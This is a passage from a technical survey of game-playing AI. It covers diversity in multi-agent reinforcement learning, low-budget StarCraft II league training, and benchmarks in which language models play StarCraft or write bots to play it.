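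where d(i, j) is the average distance between the two policies' action distributions over a set of observations. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least cost of moving the probability in one distribution to match the other. For two bell curves of the same width, it equals the distance between their centres. The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence would grow towards infinity as the curves became narrower, even if the centres stayed where they were.

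If every pair of agents is a distance of 1 apart, SND is 1 regardless of team size. If two of three agents are identical and the third is a distance of 1 from both, the pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, and SND is 0.67. Adding a fourth agent identical to the matching two lowers SND to 0.5.

SND works with continuous actions, so it does not apply directly to SMAC or to the 19 discrete actions used in the football drills. It also measures differences between policies rather than differences in what players do during a match. Agents that share a network without identity numbers have an SND of 0, even if they go to opposite ends of the field because they see different things.

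Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use SND to set a team's diversity in advance. In their method, DiCo, agent i's policy is

πᵢ(o) = π_shared(o) + (SND_target / SND_current) × δᵢ(o),

where δᵢ is the agent's individual deviation from the shared policy and SND_current is the diversity of these deviations before scaling. If it is 0.2 and the target is 0.6, DiCo triples the deviations. A target of 0 gives every agent the same policy. The reward stays the same, so researchers can change diversity without also changing what the agents are trying to achieve.

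### When more diversity does not help

These experiments provide the clearest evidence that teammates can behave differently without coordinating well. In simulated tasks that suited similar agents, teams with unrestricted separate policies became too diverse and learned more slowly than teams whose agents DiCo kept more alike. In tasks that needed diversity, the unrestricted teams settled on a poor strategy in which the agents were too similar, and DiCo found better strategies by forcing the agents to behave more differently.

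Results from CDS support the same conclusion, but less directly. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty on the individual parts of the value functions, CDS lost most of its advantage in the hard counterattack drill and the corridor battle. They concluded that too much diversity harms cooperation, but they did not measure whether removing the penalty had increased diversity. The agents may instead have learned more slowly because they shared less of their experience.

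Fu and colleagues studied another kind of diversity, in which a team can solve the same problem in several ways. Their agents chose actions in sequence, each knowing what the earlier ones had chosen. In a game where four agents had to pick four different numbers, this method learned all 24 solutions, while separate policies learned only one. Both approaches could earn the full reward, so the extra variety did not raise the score.

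In football, the sequential method produced a series of short passes between three players, while the other methods learned to shoot from a distance. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sequential method learns more slowly, especially with many agents, and recommend it when the goal is to find varied behaviour. It also requires agents to know their teammates' current choices, which standard SMAC does not allow.

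Recent methods adjust diversity or encourage it indirectly. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that changes DiCo's diversity target during training. In six versions of two tasks, the method kept diversity low when similar policies worked well and raised it when the task needed different ones. Its average performance matched or exceeded that of DiCo with the best fixed target found by a search. Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, reward teammates for competing with one another and report that this led to more varied strategies and better performance.

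### When a team needs specialists

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, derive a test of whether diversity benefits a team, based on how the team earns its reward. Each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One function, T, combines the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and another, U, combines the task scores into the team's reward. The benefit of diversity is the best reward the team can earn when its members may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can earn when they must all divide it the same way.

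The table shows this for two agents and two tasks.

| Score for each task (T) | Team reward (U) | Best with identical agents | Best if agents can differ | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest effort | lower of the two scores | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| highest effort | average of the two scores | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| highest effort | higher of the two scores | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| average effort | lower of the two scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
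| lowest effort | lower of the two scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, the team has to complete both tasks, each of which needs only one agent. Identical agents can only give half their effort to each task, while specialists can complete both. If agents must put all their effort into one task, this becomes the XOR game, and identical agents earn 0. In the third row, completing one task is enough, so both agents can do the same one. Similarly, agents focusing fire in StarCraft should all choose the same target, which may partly explain why shared policies do so well on SMAC.

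In general, whether diversity helps depends on how the score T changes when the same total effort is spread less evenly among the agents. If T always rises (a strictly Schur-convex function), specialists have an advantage, unless the best plan for identical agents is to put all their effort into a single task. If T never rises (a Schur-concave function), diversity has no benefit.

Amir and colleagues tested the theory by training teams whose agents had separate networks and teams whose agents shared one. With four agents and four tasks, the benefit of separate networks matched the predictions. The theory also predicted which rewards would favour separate networks in three other settings: reaching different goals, chasing two opponents, and a football drill in which one player had to score while the other blocked an opponent.

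The benefit of separate networks disappeared as agents sharing a network received richer observations, including information about one another. These observations distinguished one agent's situation from another's, so the same network could choose different actions for each agent. A team whose members need to do different jobs may therefore not need a separate network for each of them.

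## Full strategy games on small computing budgets

Researchers often study short battles and drills because learning a full strategy game takes so much computing power. AlphaStar's league used 50,400 processor cores and 3,072 cores of Google's machine-learning chips, and ran 192,000 matches at once. Later teams used much less hardware to train agents that could compete with professional StarCraft II players. But each team's league used only one race and one map, so none reproduced AlphaStar's Grandmaster ratings with all three races.

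### Three smaller leagues

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a Zerg agent from Tencent. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes StarCraft Commander, a Terran agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), also at Tencent, present the Protoss agent ROA-Star in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. Like AlphaStar, all three agents first imitated human replays and then went through league training.

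| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races and maps in the league | 3 races, 4 maps | Zerg, 1 map | Terran, 1 map | Protoss, 1 map |
| Chips for the networks | 3,072 TPU cores | 144 graphics cards | total not published | 256 graphics cards |
| Processor cores | 50,400 | 13,440 | total not published | 18,400 |
| Matches at once | 192,000 | 6,720 | about 1,000 per agent | 9,600 |
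| League training | 44 days | 57 days | 58 days | 50 days |
| Human replays | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 | 120,938 |
| Games won against Grandmasters and professionals | Grandmaster rating on Battle.net | 11 of 12 | 12 of 14 | 35 of 65 |

ROA-Star's totals include the hardware for all four of its learning agents. These budgets are small only compared with AlphaStar's. One graphics card would need about 22 years to provide the computing time used by TStarBot-X, and 35 years for ROA-Star.

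The scores in the last row are not comparable because the opponents and conditions differed. TStarBot-X also won all 24 of its games against two players from Master, the league below Grandmaster, but neither normally played Zerg. SCC's final version beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Four games are too few to show how SCC would do once the players had studied it. SCC had no limit on its actions per minute and averaged about 400 by the end of training, compared with the 259 that Han and colleagues report for AlphaStar's Zerg agent.

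### Why a smaller copy of AlphaStar's league failed

Han and colleagues first copied AlphaStar's league with five agents instead of twelve. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of units.

The exploiters were too weak to prevent this. AlphaStar's exploiters regularly restarted from the imitation network and could become competitive again within a day or two. The same amount of training took more than ten days on Tencent's hardware, and when the team shortened it, the exploiters could not catch up with the main agent. They also had a worse starting point, because TStarBot-X's imitation network often lost to players in Platinum, a league below the level of AlphaStar's imitation network.

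To make the exploiters stronger, the team trained six extra imitation networks, each on replays that featured a particular unit or strategy. It also let an exploiter continue training from an earlier exploiter that won 20 to 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, instead of starting again.

Hand-written rules helped the main agent react to what it saw. One rule tells it to prepare defences against flying units after it sees one. In situations that a rule covers, training adds the penalty

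L = KL(π_rule(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)),

which measures how far the agent's policy π is from the rule's. If the rule names a single action and the agent gives it probability p, the penalty is −log p, or 4.6 at 1 per cent and 0.7 at 50 per cent. Elsewhere the penalty is zero.

In week-long comparisons, the varied exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger, while the hand-written rules added little. A penalty that kept each agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier produced a bigger gain. The rules therefore probably account for little of TStarBot-X's success, although a week may be too short to show their full value.

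Wang and colleagues also found that exploiters took longer and longer to train from the imitation network. They started new exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a particular human strategy. One such strategy was the reaper rush, an early attack that exploiters rarely learned to execute well when rewarded only for winning. The main agent then learned to defend against it.

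### Giving professionals time to adapt

AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net had little chance to study it. Huang and colleagues point to replays in which Grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar with a cannon rush, an early attack using defensive buildings. They also note that AlphaStar rarely scouted.

ROA-Star is designed to fix both weaknesses. When an exploiter restarts, half of the time it has to follow a human strategy that the main agent carries out badly, which exposes the main agent to unfamiliar plans. In another 30 per cent of restarts, the exploiter starts from the main agent and practises one of the strategies that win most often.

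A separate network, trained on human replays, predicts what the opponent has hidden in the fog. ROA-Star receives these predictions in compressed form, and training rewards it when scouting improves them. If H(t) is the prediction error at time t, measured as cross-entropy, the reward is

r = max(H(t) − H_min, 0),

where H_min is the lowest error in the next 30 seconds. Suppose the network gives a hidden building a probability of 0.25, and then 0.8 after a scout has looked around. The error for that building falls from 1.39 to 0.22, so the reward is 1.17. AlphaStar's training had no reward for scouting.

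The team compared ROA-Star with its own copy of AlphaStar after ten days of training on the same hardware. Against all the agents from both leagues, ROA-Star won an average of 84 per cent of its games and the copy won 70 per cent. The gap was much wider against each one's hardest opponent, where ROA-Star won at least 44 per cent and the copy won only 1 per cent.

Three professionals then played 20 games each against the final agent, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays and try any strategy. ROA-Star won 12 games against Cyan and 10 each against Jieshi and MacSed. Its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, who was ranked second among Protoss players at the time, winning one 2–0 and losing the other 1–2.

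This was a better test of robustness than AlphaStar's, and ROA-Star showed no obvious large weakness. But the paper goes too far in calling the agent "superhuman". The agent won 32 of the 60 games in the longer series, which is consistent with being no better than its opponents, and its win rate was falling, so it is unclear who would have won an even longer series.

### Learning only from recorded games

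Most of the hardware used in league training generates new games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* avoids generating games for training by using offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. The agent may play StarCraft II to measure its progress but cannot learn from those games.

The dataset contains 1.4 million games, or more than 30 years of play, by players in the top 22 per cent. Unlike the three smaller leagues, the benchmark requires one agent to play all three races on ten maps.

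Learning from recordings is difficult because they do not show what would have happened after a different action. If an agent overestimates the value of an action that no player tried, it cannot try the action and discover the mistake. Offline Q-learning, which chooses actions by their estimated value, won no games against the "very hard" built-in AI.

The best methods stayed closer to the human players. In the offline actor-critic method, a network first learns V_human(s), the result that players typically went on to achieve from situation s. Training then judges each recorded action by

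δ = r + γV_human(s′) − V_human(s).

If an attack raised V_human's estimate from 0.1 to 0.3, δ is about +0.2, and training makes the attack more likely. V_human itself stays fixed throughout training. When the researchers replaced it with an estimator of the new agent's own results, play improved briefly and then got worse.

Another successful agent used MuZero, a method that learns to predict how a game will develop. It imitated people during training and searched through possible actions only when playing. When trained on search results instead, it favoured a few overvalued actions.

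| Agent | Elo rating | Games won against the "very hard" AI |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero with search during play | 1,578 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic, more stable version | 1,563 | 97% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 | 98% |
| Imitation, then further training on top players | 1,485 | 95% |
| Imitation | 1,380 | 88% |
| AlphaStar's imitation agent, one network for all races | 1,171 | 75% |
| AlphaStar's imitation agents, one per race, further trained on top players | 1,545 | 94% |
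| Final AlphaStar | 2,968 | 100% |

The more stable actor-critic won 93 per cent of its games against the version of AlphaStar's imitation agent that used one network for all three races, and the other two offline methods won 90 per cent. The offline agents were about level with the stronger version, which had a separate network for each race. Better tuning explains much of the progress, since plain imitation alone gained 209 points over the original single-network agent.

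The final AlphaStar, which went on to learn from new games, is almost 1,400 points ahead of every offline agent. But it used several orders of magnitude more computing power, so the comparison does not show how much learning from new games helps on an equal budget.

Imitation learning may need fewer replays than AlphaStar used. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, training on a tenth of the replays gave nearly the same result as training on all of them. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 4,638 and 105,034 replays with otherwise identical settings, and both reached a peak win rate of just over 70 per cent against the "elite" built-in AI. The larger set helped only when each training update used more data.

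Built-in opponents may not test everything that matters in a full game. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, an imitation network without memory won 84 per cent of its games against the "very hard" AI, while one with an LSTM won 70 per cent. A network that used a transformer for memory did slightly better than the one without memory, after twice as much training. Fog of war should make memory valuable, but beating this opponent may require little knowledge of what the fog hides.

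### µRTS: the same structure on a small grid

Another way to save computation is to use a simpler game. In µRTS (or microRTS), players collect resources, build bases and barracks, and fight with a few types of unit on a grid. *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (2019) notes that the game still has simultaneous actions that take time to complete, many options to choose from, and real-time decisions.

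*Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned the full game in 63 hours on one graphics card and three virtual processors. Its training used PPO, as OpenAI Five's did. The agent won 91 per cent of its games against 13 bots, including past competition winners, and had a winning record against all 13.

Ruling out illegal orders, known as action masking, was essential. PySC2 masks unavailable functions but not invalid arguments, such as an impossible target. In µRTS, this partial masking barely helped, while masking every invalid choice improved results considerably.

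The agent played on only one map, 16 squares by 16, and always started in the same corner. The games had no fog of war and no randomness. The agent had also trained against four of the 13 bots, so the overall win rate partly measures how well it had learned to beat familiar programs.

Huang and colleagues wanted to train the agent against Droplet, its hardest opponent, but Droplet's search made games too slow. Droplet often destroyed the agent's first barracks, and the agent kept trying to rebuild until it ran out of resources. Exploiters in a league address this kind of weakness, but they require much more computation.

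The rewards also caused problems. The agent received 10 for winning, 1 for each resource it harvested and 4 for each combat unit it built, but repeated training runs with similar total rewards had very different win rates. Because training took little compute, the researchers could run each design four times and test the best run, which would be harder to do with AlphaStar's full league.

### Choosing among scripts

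Hierarchical methods keep the original game but reduce the number of decisions. In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2022) extracted common sequences of actions from expert play. Their agent chooses among these sequences, called macro-actions, which shrinks its action space about tenfold. According to the ROA-Star paper, this approach can beat the built-in AI with very little computation, but it has not reached professional level.

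*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to battles. The method first decides how finely to divide the army into groups of nearby units, then gives each group a script, such as focusing fire, kiting or retreating. For example, ten units with 15 possible actions each have about 580 billion joint actions, while two groups with five possible scripts each have only 25 combinations.

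With so few choices, the method can store its values in tables instead of neural networks. To describe a battle, it adds 16 to the map square under each friendly unit and smaller numbers to the squares around it, and subtracts the same amounts for enemies. It then condenses the distribution of these numbers into a short code. Similar battles in different parts of the map can share a code, so the method can use what it learned from one in the other.

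Bai and colleagues report that their method was competitive with deep learning methods in six uneven battles and needed less training data. People can inspect its tables to see which script it prefers. But it can only combine prewritten tactics, and its representation of the battle leaves out the terrain. That could matter in a fight like SMAC's corridor, where the zealots win by standing in a narrow passage.

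### Warcraft III on one desktop

In October 2026, a Reddit user called ToraxXx presented an agent for Warcraft III, another RTS game by Blizzard. Voss (2026) reports in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* that the agent wins 90 per cent of its games against the "insane" built-in AI, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. The developer trained the agent on one desktop computer, without human games or hand-written strategies.

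The agent trained against the built-in AI as well as against itself, though Voss describes the method as self-play. The program adjusted the built-in AI's income to keep the agent's win rate near 50 per cent. Because the agent had trained against its test opponent, it may have learned to exploit that opponent's habits, as agents did in SMAC and Honor of Kings Arena.

The article omits the number of test games, the training time, and the races and maps used. The 90 per cent figure is also Voss's summary of the developer's post. If the figure is right, one person can now train an agent to overcome a large material disadvantage in a commercial strategy game. Matches against people, or against bots the agent had not faced before, would show whether it can do more than beat this one program.

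### What the savings removed from the test

Part of the computing savings in StarCraft II clearly comes from playing a single race. AlphaStar trained four agents for each of three races, so dropping two races cuts the computation to a third. ROA-Star also processed about 4.3 times fewer steps per agent, which brings its total reduction to about 13 times. TStarBot-X processed about 23 times fewer steps than AlphaStar's whole league, or about eight times fewer than the league's share for one race. The effect of using one map is harder to isolate because none of the teams trained the same league on several maps.

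| Simplification | Examples | What the test no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| One race | TStarBot-X, SCC, ROA-Star | playing and countering races with different units |
| One map | the same three, Gym-µRTS | adapting strategy to new terrain |
| No camera | TStarBot-X | deciding which part of the map to watch |
| No fog of war | Gym-µRTS | scouting, memory and guessing |
| Human replays | AlphaStar and the three smaller leagues | discovering good strategies from scratch |
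| Scripts and macro-actions | Bai and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | inventing the tactics that the scripts contain |
| Numbers instead of pixels | AlphaStar, Gym-µRTS, the Warcraft III agent | recognising units and buildings by sight |

SCC provides some evidence that an agent can play outside the conditions of its league. Its reinforcement learning used only Terran mirror matches on one map, yet it won at least 96 per cent of its games against the strongest cheating AI when facing other races and on an unfamiliar map. However, it had seen the other races in human replays, and the cheating AI was much weaker than professional players.

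Voss credits numerical inputs with making the Warcraft III project possible on one desktop. These inputs save the work of processing images, but AlphaStar also received lists of units and their properties, so they cannot explain why its training took so much more computation. A more likely reason is that AlphaStar needed a league of strong, varied agents to prepare for human Grandmasters, while the Warcraft III agent only had to beat one scripted opponent.

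## Language models that play StarCraft or write programs to play it

The agents described so far learned strategy games by playing them or by imitating human players. Large language models learn from text, which includes strategy guides and build orders for StarCraft, so they can attempt the game without training on any matches. Researchers either have the model give orders during a match or have it write a bot beforehand that plays without it.

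### Orders in text

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) began this line of work with TextStarCraft II, an environment that describes in words the player's resources, units, buildings, research and current construction, along with any visible enemies. The model replies with commands such as training a unit or constructing a building. Scripts place the buildings and control the units in a fight, so the model handles only macromanagement.

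Ma and colleagues call the language model only once every several steps, because calling it at every step would be too slow and expensive. They collect several observations, shorten each one (usually with fixed rules) and send the model a combined summary. The model analyses the situation and lists several actions, which go into a queue, and the game carries out one per step. The drawback is that the situation has already changed by the time the game reaches the last action.

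StarCraft II's built-in AI has ten levels, and the top three cheat. Against level 5, GPT-4-Turbo won 12 of 20 games, GPT-3.5 won 11, Gemini Pro 5, GLM-4 4 and Claude 2.1 3. Ma and colleagues also trained small open models on records of GPT-3.5's games. One with 1.8 billion parameters won 8 of 20, and the small models mostly mass-produced one unit, the stalker. Training on all the games produced 28 wins in 100, while training on only the quarter of winning games that made the best use of the available population produced 54.

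So a small model could come close to GPT-4-Turbo's win rate by copying one workable plan, which suggests that beating level 5 takes little strategic reasoning. Ma and colleagues also report that their fine-tuned models played about as well as Gold league players, who rank below Platinum. Scripts fought the battles, so all these results reflect both the model and the scripts.

Later environments and agents include LLM-PySC2, which adds images and outside knowledge; StarEvolve, which separates strategic planning from tactics; and Comm-CoT, which divides the task among several agents (*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, 2026). But Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *ROAR* (2026) that LLM-PySC2 pauses the game while the model prepares its answer, so the model does not have to play in real time.

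### A fast model and a slow one

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the game run and divides the work between two models. JEV, a commercial model that picks one option from a list, chooses a command up to once a second and typically answers in 0.42 seconds. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, typically takes 28 seconds to write a plan. The plan sets targets for workers and bases, reserves resources for important purchases, and specifies when the army should attack or retreat. JEV follows the current plan until the next one is ready.

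Together the two models won one game against the built-in AI at level 5, one at level 6 and two at level 7, the highest level at which the AI does not cheat. They lost their only game at level 8, where the AI can see more of the map than a player can. The four wins cost an average of $3.71 each, and GPT-6 accounted for 96 per cent of that cost.

JEV alone played one game against level 2 and had not won after 20 minutes. It never built a second base. A new base costs 400 minerals, and the option to build one appeared on JEV's list only when the player could afford it. According to the game log, JEV kept spending on cheaper things and never had more than 335 minerals, so the option never appeared. When a plan called for a new base, the program could hide cheaper purchases until the player had saved enough. JEV alone also ordered five attacks that it reversed within two seconds, which never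 happened in the four wins.

These games do not show how much the planning contributed, because between the two versions the researchers also improved the descriptions of the options and the code that carries out orders. Part of the planning is also in that code, which enforces the savings and the minimum length of an attack. All the games used the same map and pair of races.

The system did much worse when it had to control individual units. On 35 battle maps from SMAC-Hard, JEV chose each unit's action separately, although all the units shared what they saw and followed a common plan from GPT-6. It won 7 of 105 battles, compared with 3 without a plan. Healers often picked the same patient. The game rejected 500 healing orders because another unit was already treating the target. In 378 cases, the healer could next choose between that target and an alternative, and in 243 of them it chose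 the rejected target again. A shared plan and shared vision were not enough to divide the work, because JEV chose each unit's action without information about the others' current choices.

### Losing while the model reasons

In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, language models play the original StarCraft against each other without pauses. They run as coding agents, which can write and run commands. Each system in the published top ten played 18 games. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest published reasoning setting, won all 18, and Anthropic's Claude Fable won 15.

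Swerdlow nevertheless judged that none of the models played above beginner level, and expected that a beginner using one simple rush would beat them all. Older models tended to treat the game as turn-based and lost their bases while still reasoning. In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 sent only six batches of commands and never produced a combat unit. Sending a single worker to harass the enemy base worked surprisingly well, because the opposing model could spend dozens of seconds deciding how to respond.

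Some of the OpenAI agents created separate subagents for the economy, army production and army control. These subagents communicated little, and the one controlling the army often sent each new unit straight into battle because it had no information about the others' plans for a larger force. Skynet, the hand-written bot from 2011, had lost soldiers the same way, but because of a poor rule rather than poor communication. The subagents worked together much better when Swerdlow helped direct the agents.

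The top ten systems averaged between 8 and 26 actions a minute. JEV-Star had a similar rate, about 17 commands a minute excluding decisions to wait, yet it beat level 7. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting actions, and one JEV-Star command can make a whole army attack. Much of the difference in results may therefore come from how much the game interface automates for the model.

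### ROAR: the cost of a delay

Wang and colleagues presented ROAR in October 2026. It tests large multimodal models, which take images as well as text, in a shooter with up to four players. Shooters leave much less time for reflection than StarCraft. In the cooperative level, four agents collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. In other levels, four agents fight each other, either individually or in teams of two, or one agent collects coins alone. Each agent sees only its own view and cannot send messages.

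The same game can run turn-based, waiting for every model to answer, or in real time, advancing every 250 or 40 milliseconds whether or not an answer has arrived. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two levels without opposing players.

| Player | Typical delay | Team of four, turn-based | Team, 250 ms | Team, 40 ms | Alone, turn-based | Alone, 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
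| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Scripted bot | none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the best player when the game waited for its responses. In real time, the much weaker Qwen 3.5 27B was a better teammate, and a simple script beat every model. These were not the strongest models available by October 2026, and the researchers had turned off extended reasoning, which would have lengthened the delays.

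Wang and colleagues conclude that cooperation is especially sensitive to delay, but the scores for agents playing alone make that less certain. Gemini lost 95 per cent of its score in a team and 83 per cent by itself, so most of the loss did not depend on having teammates.

The test's rules also exaggerate the harm done by slow answers. Each action lasts for one step, and an agent whose next action is not ready stands still. A step lasts 40 milliseconds and Gemini takes 3.2 seconds to answer, so it acts in about one step out of 81. Some of its decisions must have been out of date by the time it acted on them, but it was also motionless nearly all the time. A version in which agents kept walking until they received a new order would help separate these two effects.

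In the levels with opponents, slow answers hurt the strong models and slightly helped the weak ones. Qwen 3.5 9B's score in the four-way fight rose from 0.09 to 0.12 at 40 milliseconds, probably because its opponents played worse.

Wang and colleagues also let a single call to Gemini see all four players' views and choose all their actions. This improved teamwork when the game waited for the model, but raised the typical delay from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. When the game did not wait, the advantage shrank at 250 milliseconds and largely disappeared at 40 milliseconds. In SMAC, agents must decide separately because each sees only part of the battle. ROAR adds another reason for separate decisions, since a central controller may have more information but respond too late.

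### A proposed match at League of Legends

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model his company xAI was developing, play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends is a MOBA for two teams of five, like Dota 2. Grok would see the screen only through a camera, with vision no sharper than normal human eyesight, and could not react or click faster than a human. T1, the South Korean team that had just won the world championship, replied that it was ready. The match does not appear to have taken place.

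Musk's conditions address the main complaints about OpenAI Five, which concerned its direct access to game data and its reaction time. They would also make the match very hard for a model with delays like those in ROAR. They do not specify whether one model would control all five heroes or five copies would play separately. One model with a single plan would avoid most of the problem of coordinating teammates, so its win would show less about teamwork than a win by five copies.

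### Gauntlet: an empty file and a hidden exam

A model can avoid the delay by writing a program before the match. Huang and Xiao (2026) study this in *Compiled Agency* with a test called Gauntlet. A coding agent receives a description of a game, an interface for playing it, ordinary programming tools and an empty file. It writes a program, plays practice games, reads the results and revises the program for as long as it chooses, with no set budget.

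When the agent stops, the program it has left in the file plays 16 games, without calling a language model, on maps and random seeds that the agent has not seen. Huang and Xiao also recover earlier versions of the program from the session's records and test them, so they can compare the agent's assessment of its progress with how well each version played.

In StarCraft II, the agent writes a Python program that plays through the game's raw interface. It develops the program against one level of the built-in AI and is then tested against that same level. At Elite, the strongest level that does not cheat, programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games. Those by Claude Fable 5, the next Claude model tested, won an average of 59 per cent, and those by GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 games in three sessions.

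The difference was larger at Cheater: Insane, the strongest level, where the computer opponent sees the whole map and collects resources faster than a player can. Every program that Fable 5 wrote for this level lost every game, while Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 games.

Huang and Xiao describe these jumps as steps between generations of models. The comparison at Elite supports this well, since both Claude models came from the same company and ran in the same coding tool. Fable 5 and Astra came from different companies and used different tools, and Huang and Xiao acknowledge that the tools may account for some of the difference. Three sessions per level is also a small sample, given that one session produced a program that wins every game and another produced one that wins fewer than a third.

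### Controllers that do not transfer upward

Huang and Xiao then tested some of the programs at levels they were not written for. Astra's best Cheater: Insane program won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. But the programs Astra wrote for Elite won at most one of six games at Insane, even though two of them had perfect scores at Elite.

An agent that practises against Elite learns whether its program beats Elite, but not how the program would cope with a much larger army arriving earlier. Agents trained against one opponent in SMAC-Hard and Honor of Kings Arena had the same weakness. A perfect score therefore shows that a program can beat the opponent it was developed against, but is weak evidence of how it would do against others.

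Gauntlet tests another kind of transfer in a free version of the turn-based game Civilization. Astra's three programs won all 48 exam games against one opponent at normal difficulty. Under seven other conditions, they won 74 per cent of the games that reached a result, and most of the decline came from adding a second opponent. With two opponents, a player may have to defend against one while attacking the other, which never happened in the games used to develop these programs.

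### How the agents find mistakes

A coding agent can read the record of a single game to look for the cause of a problem, whereas a reinforcement learning agent judges its actions from rewards over many games. In one StarCraft II session, a coding agent's program won only just before the time limit. The agent replayed the game with extra logging and found that the program had no record of any enemy buildings, so its army was wandering instead of attacking. The agent added a search pattern covering the map and sent several squads to hunt for the remaining buildings. The next test took 67 per cent less time, and the final program won 14 of its 16 exam games.

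An agent can correctly diagnose a fault in its program and still write one that plays badly. In a Civilization session, an agent worked out that its settlers were disappearing because of a food shortage, not enemy attacks, and fixed the problem, but its program won only 2 of 16 games.

The agents also did little to check their finished work. Fable 5 typically tested the exact program it submitted in only two full-length StarCraft II games on new maps or seeds. About 12 minutes in, one Astra session had a version that would have won all 16 exam games, but it submitted a later one that won 12. Agents have no access to the exam, so they cannot use it to choose their best version, but more games on unfamiliar maps would give them a better estimate of how well each version plays.

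Huang and Xiao tested whether new practice games help language models write better programs to play a small, unpublished dungeon game. They paused sessions and continued each in two copies, one with its old practice games and one with new ones. For Fable 5, the copy with new games produced the better program in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Two other Claude models showed no clear benefit. Most of one model's programs already scored close to the maximum, and the other model often did not use its practice games.

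### StarSkirmish: one hour against human-written bots

StarSkirmish tests the same ability against much stronger programs. The first version, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), was published in September. It gave language models one hour to write a C++ bot for Brood War, and their bots also played each other. The latest version, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), appeared on 15 October and measures every bot against the same 13 opponents, ten competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots.

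The model starts with the source code of the demonstration bots, libraries for analysing maps and predicting fights, and a skeleton bot that only gathers minerals. It can play practice games against the human-written bots during the hour. All games are Protoss against Protoss on three maps. Each of the nine models writes five bots, and each bot plays every opponent 18 times.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall win rate, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost just over a tenth as much per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came next, with win rates between 37 and 39 per cent. These averages include games against weaker opponents. Against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, Astra won only 7 per cent of its games, or about 19 of 270.

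The models that practised most against strong bots generally scored highest. Astra, Sol and Gemini started playing against strong bots early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. A more capable model may also choose its practice games more sensibly, so the harder practice may not have caused the better results. Fable 5.1 scored 37 per cent while practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

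The rankings also depend on the test conditions. In September, Astra and Opus 5.5 were practically tied. By October, McPheeters had changed the opponents, the scoring, the coding tools and the amount of reasoning allowed, and Astra was clearly ahead. The new scoring uses win rates against 13 fixed opponents instead of Elo ratings. This makes future models easier to compare with current ones, but a bot's score still depends on which opponents McPheeters chose.

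### Why the two results are compatible

Astra can write a program that beats StarCraft II's strongest cheating AI, but its Brood War bots lose nearly every game to the best human-written bots.

| | Gauntlet, StarCraft II | StarSkirmish v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Game | StarCraft II | StarCraft: Brood War |
| Opponent | the built-in AI | bots written for competition |
| Time to write the program | until the agent stops | one hour |
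| Starting material | an empty file | a skeleton, demonstration bots and libraries |
| Test maps | maps the agent has not seen | three maps available for practice |
| Astra's result against the hardest opponents | 16, 5 and 12 wins out of 16 | 7 per cent |

The time limit explains some of the difference, but it is probably not the main reason. When Astra wrote programs for Elite in Gauntlet, their average score reached 14.3 out of 16 within the first hour. McPheeters plans versions with much longer sessions.

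The opponents probably matter more. The built-in AI is designed for ordinary players, and at its highest level it makes up for weak decisions with extra resources and information. Programmers wrote Stardust and its rivals to beat other bots, and improved them by testing them against strong programs. An agent can beat a predictable script, even one with extra resources, by finding something it handles badly. After years of competition, a bot has fewer such weaknesses that an agent could find in an hour.

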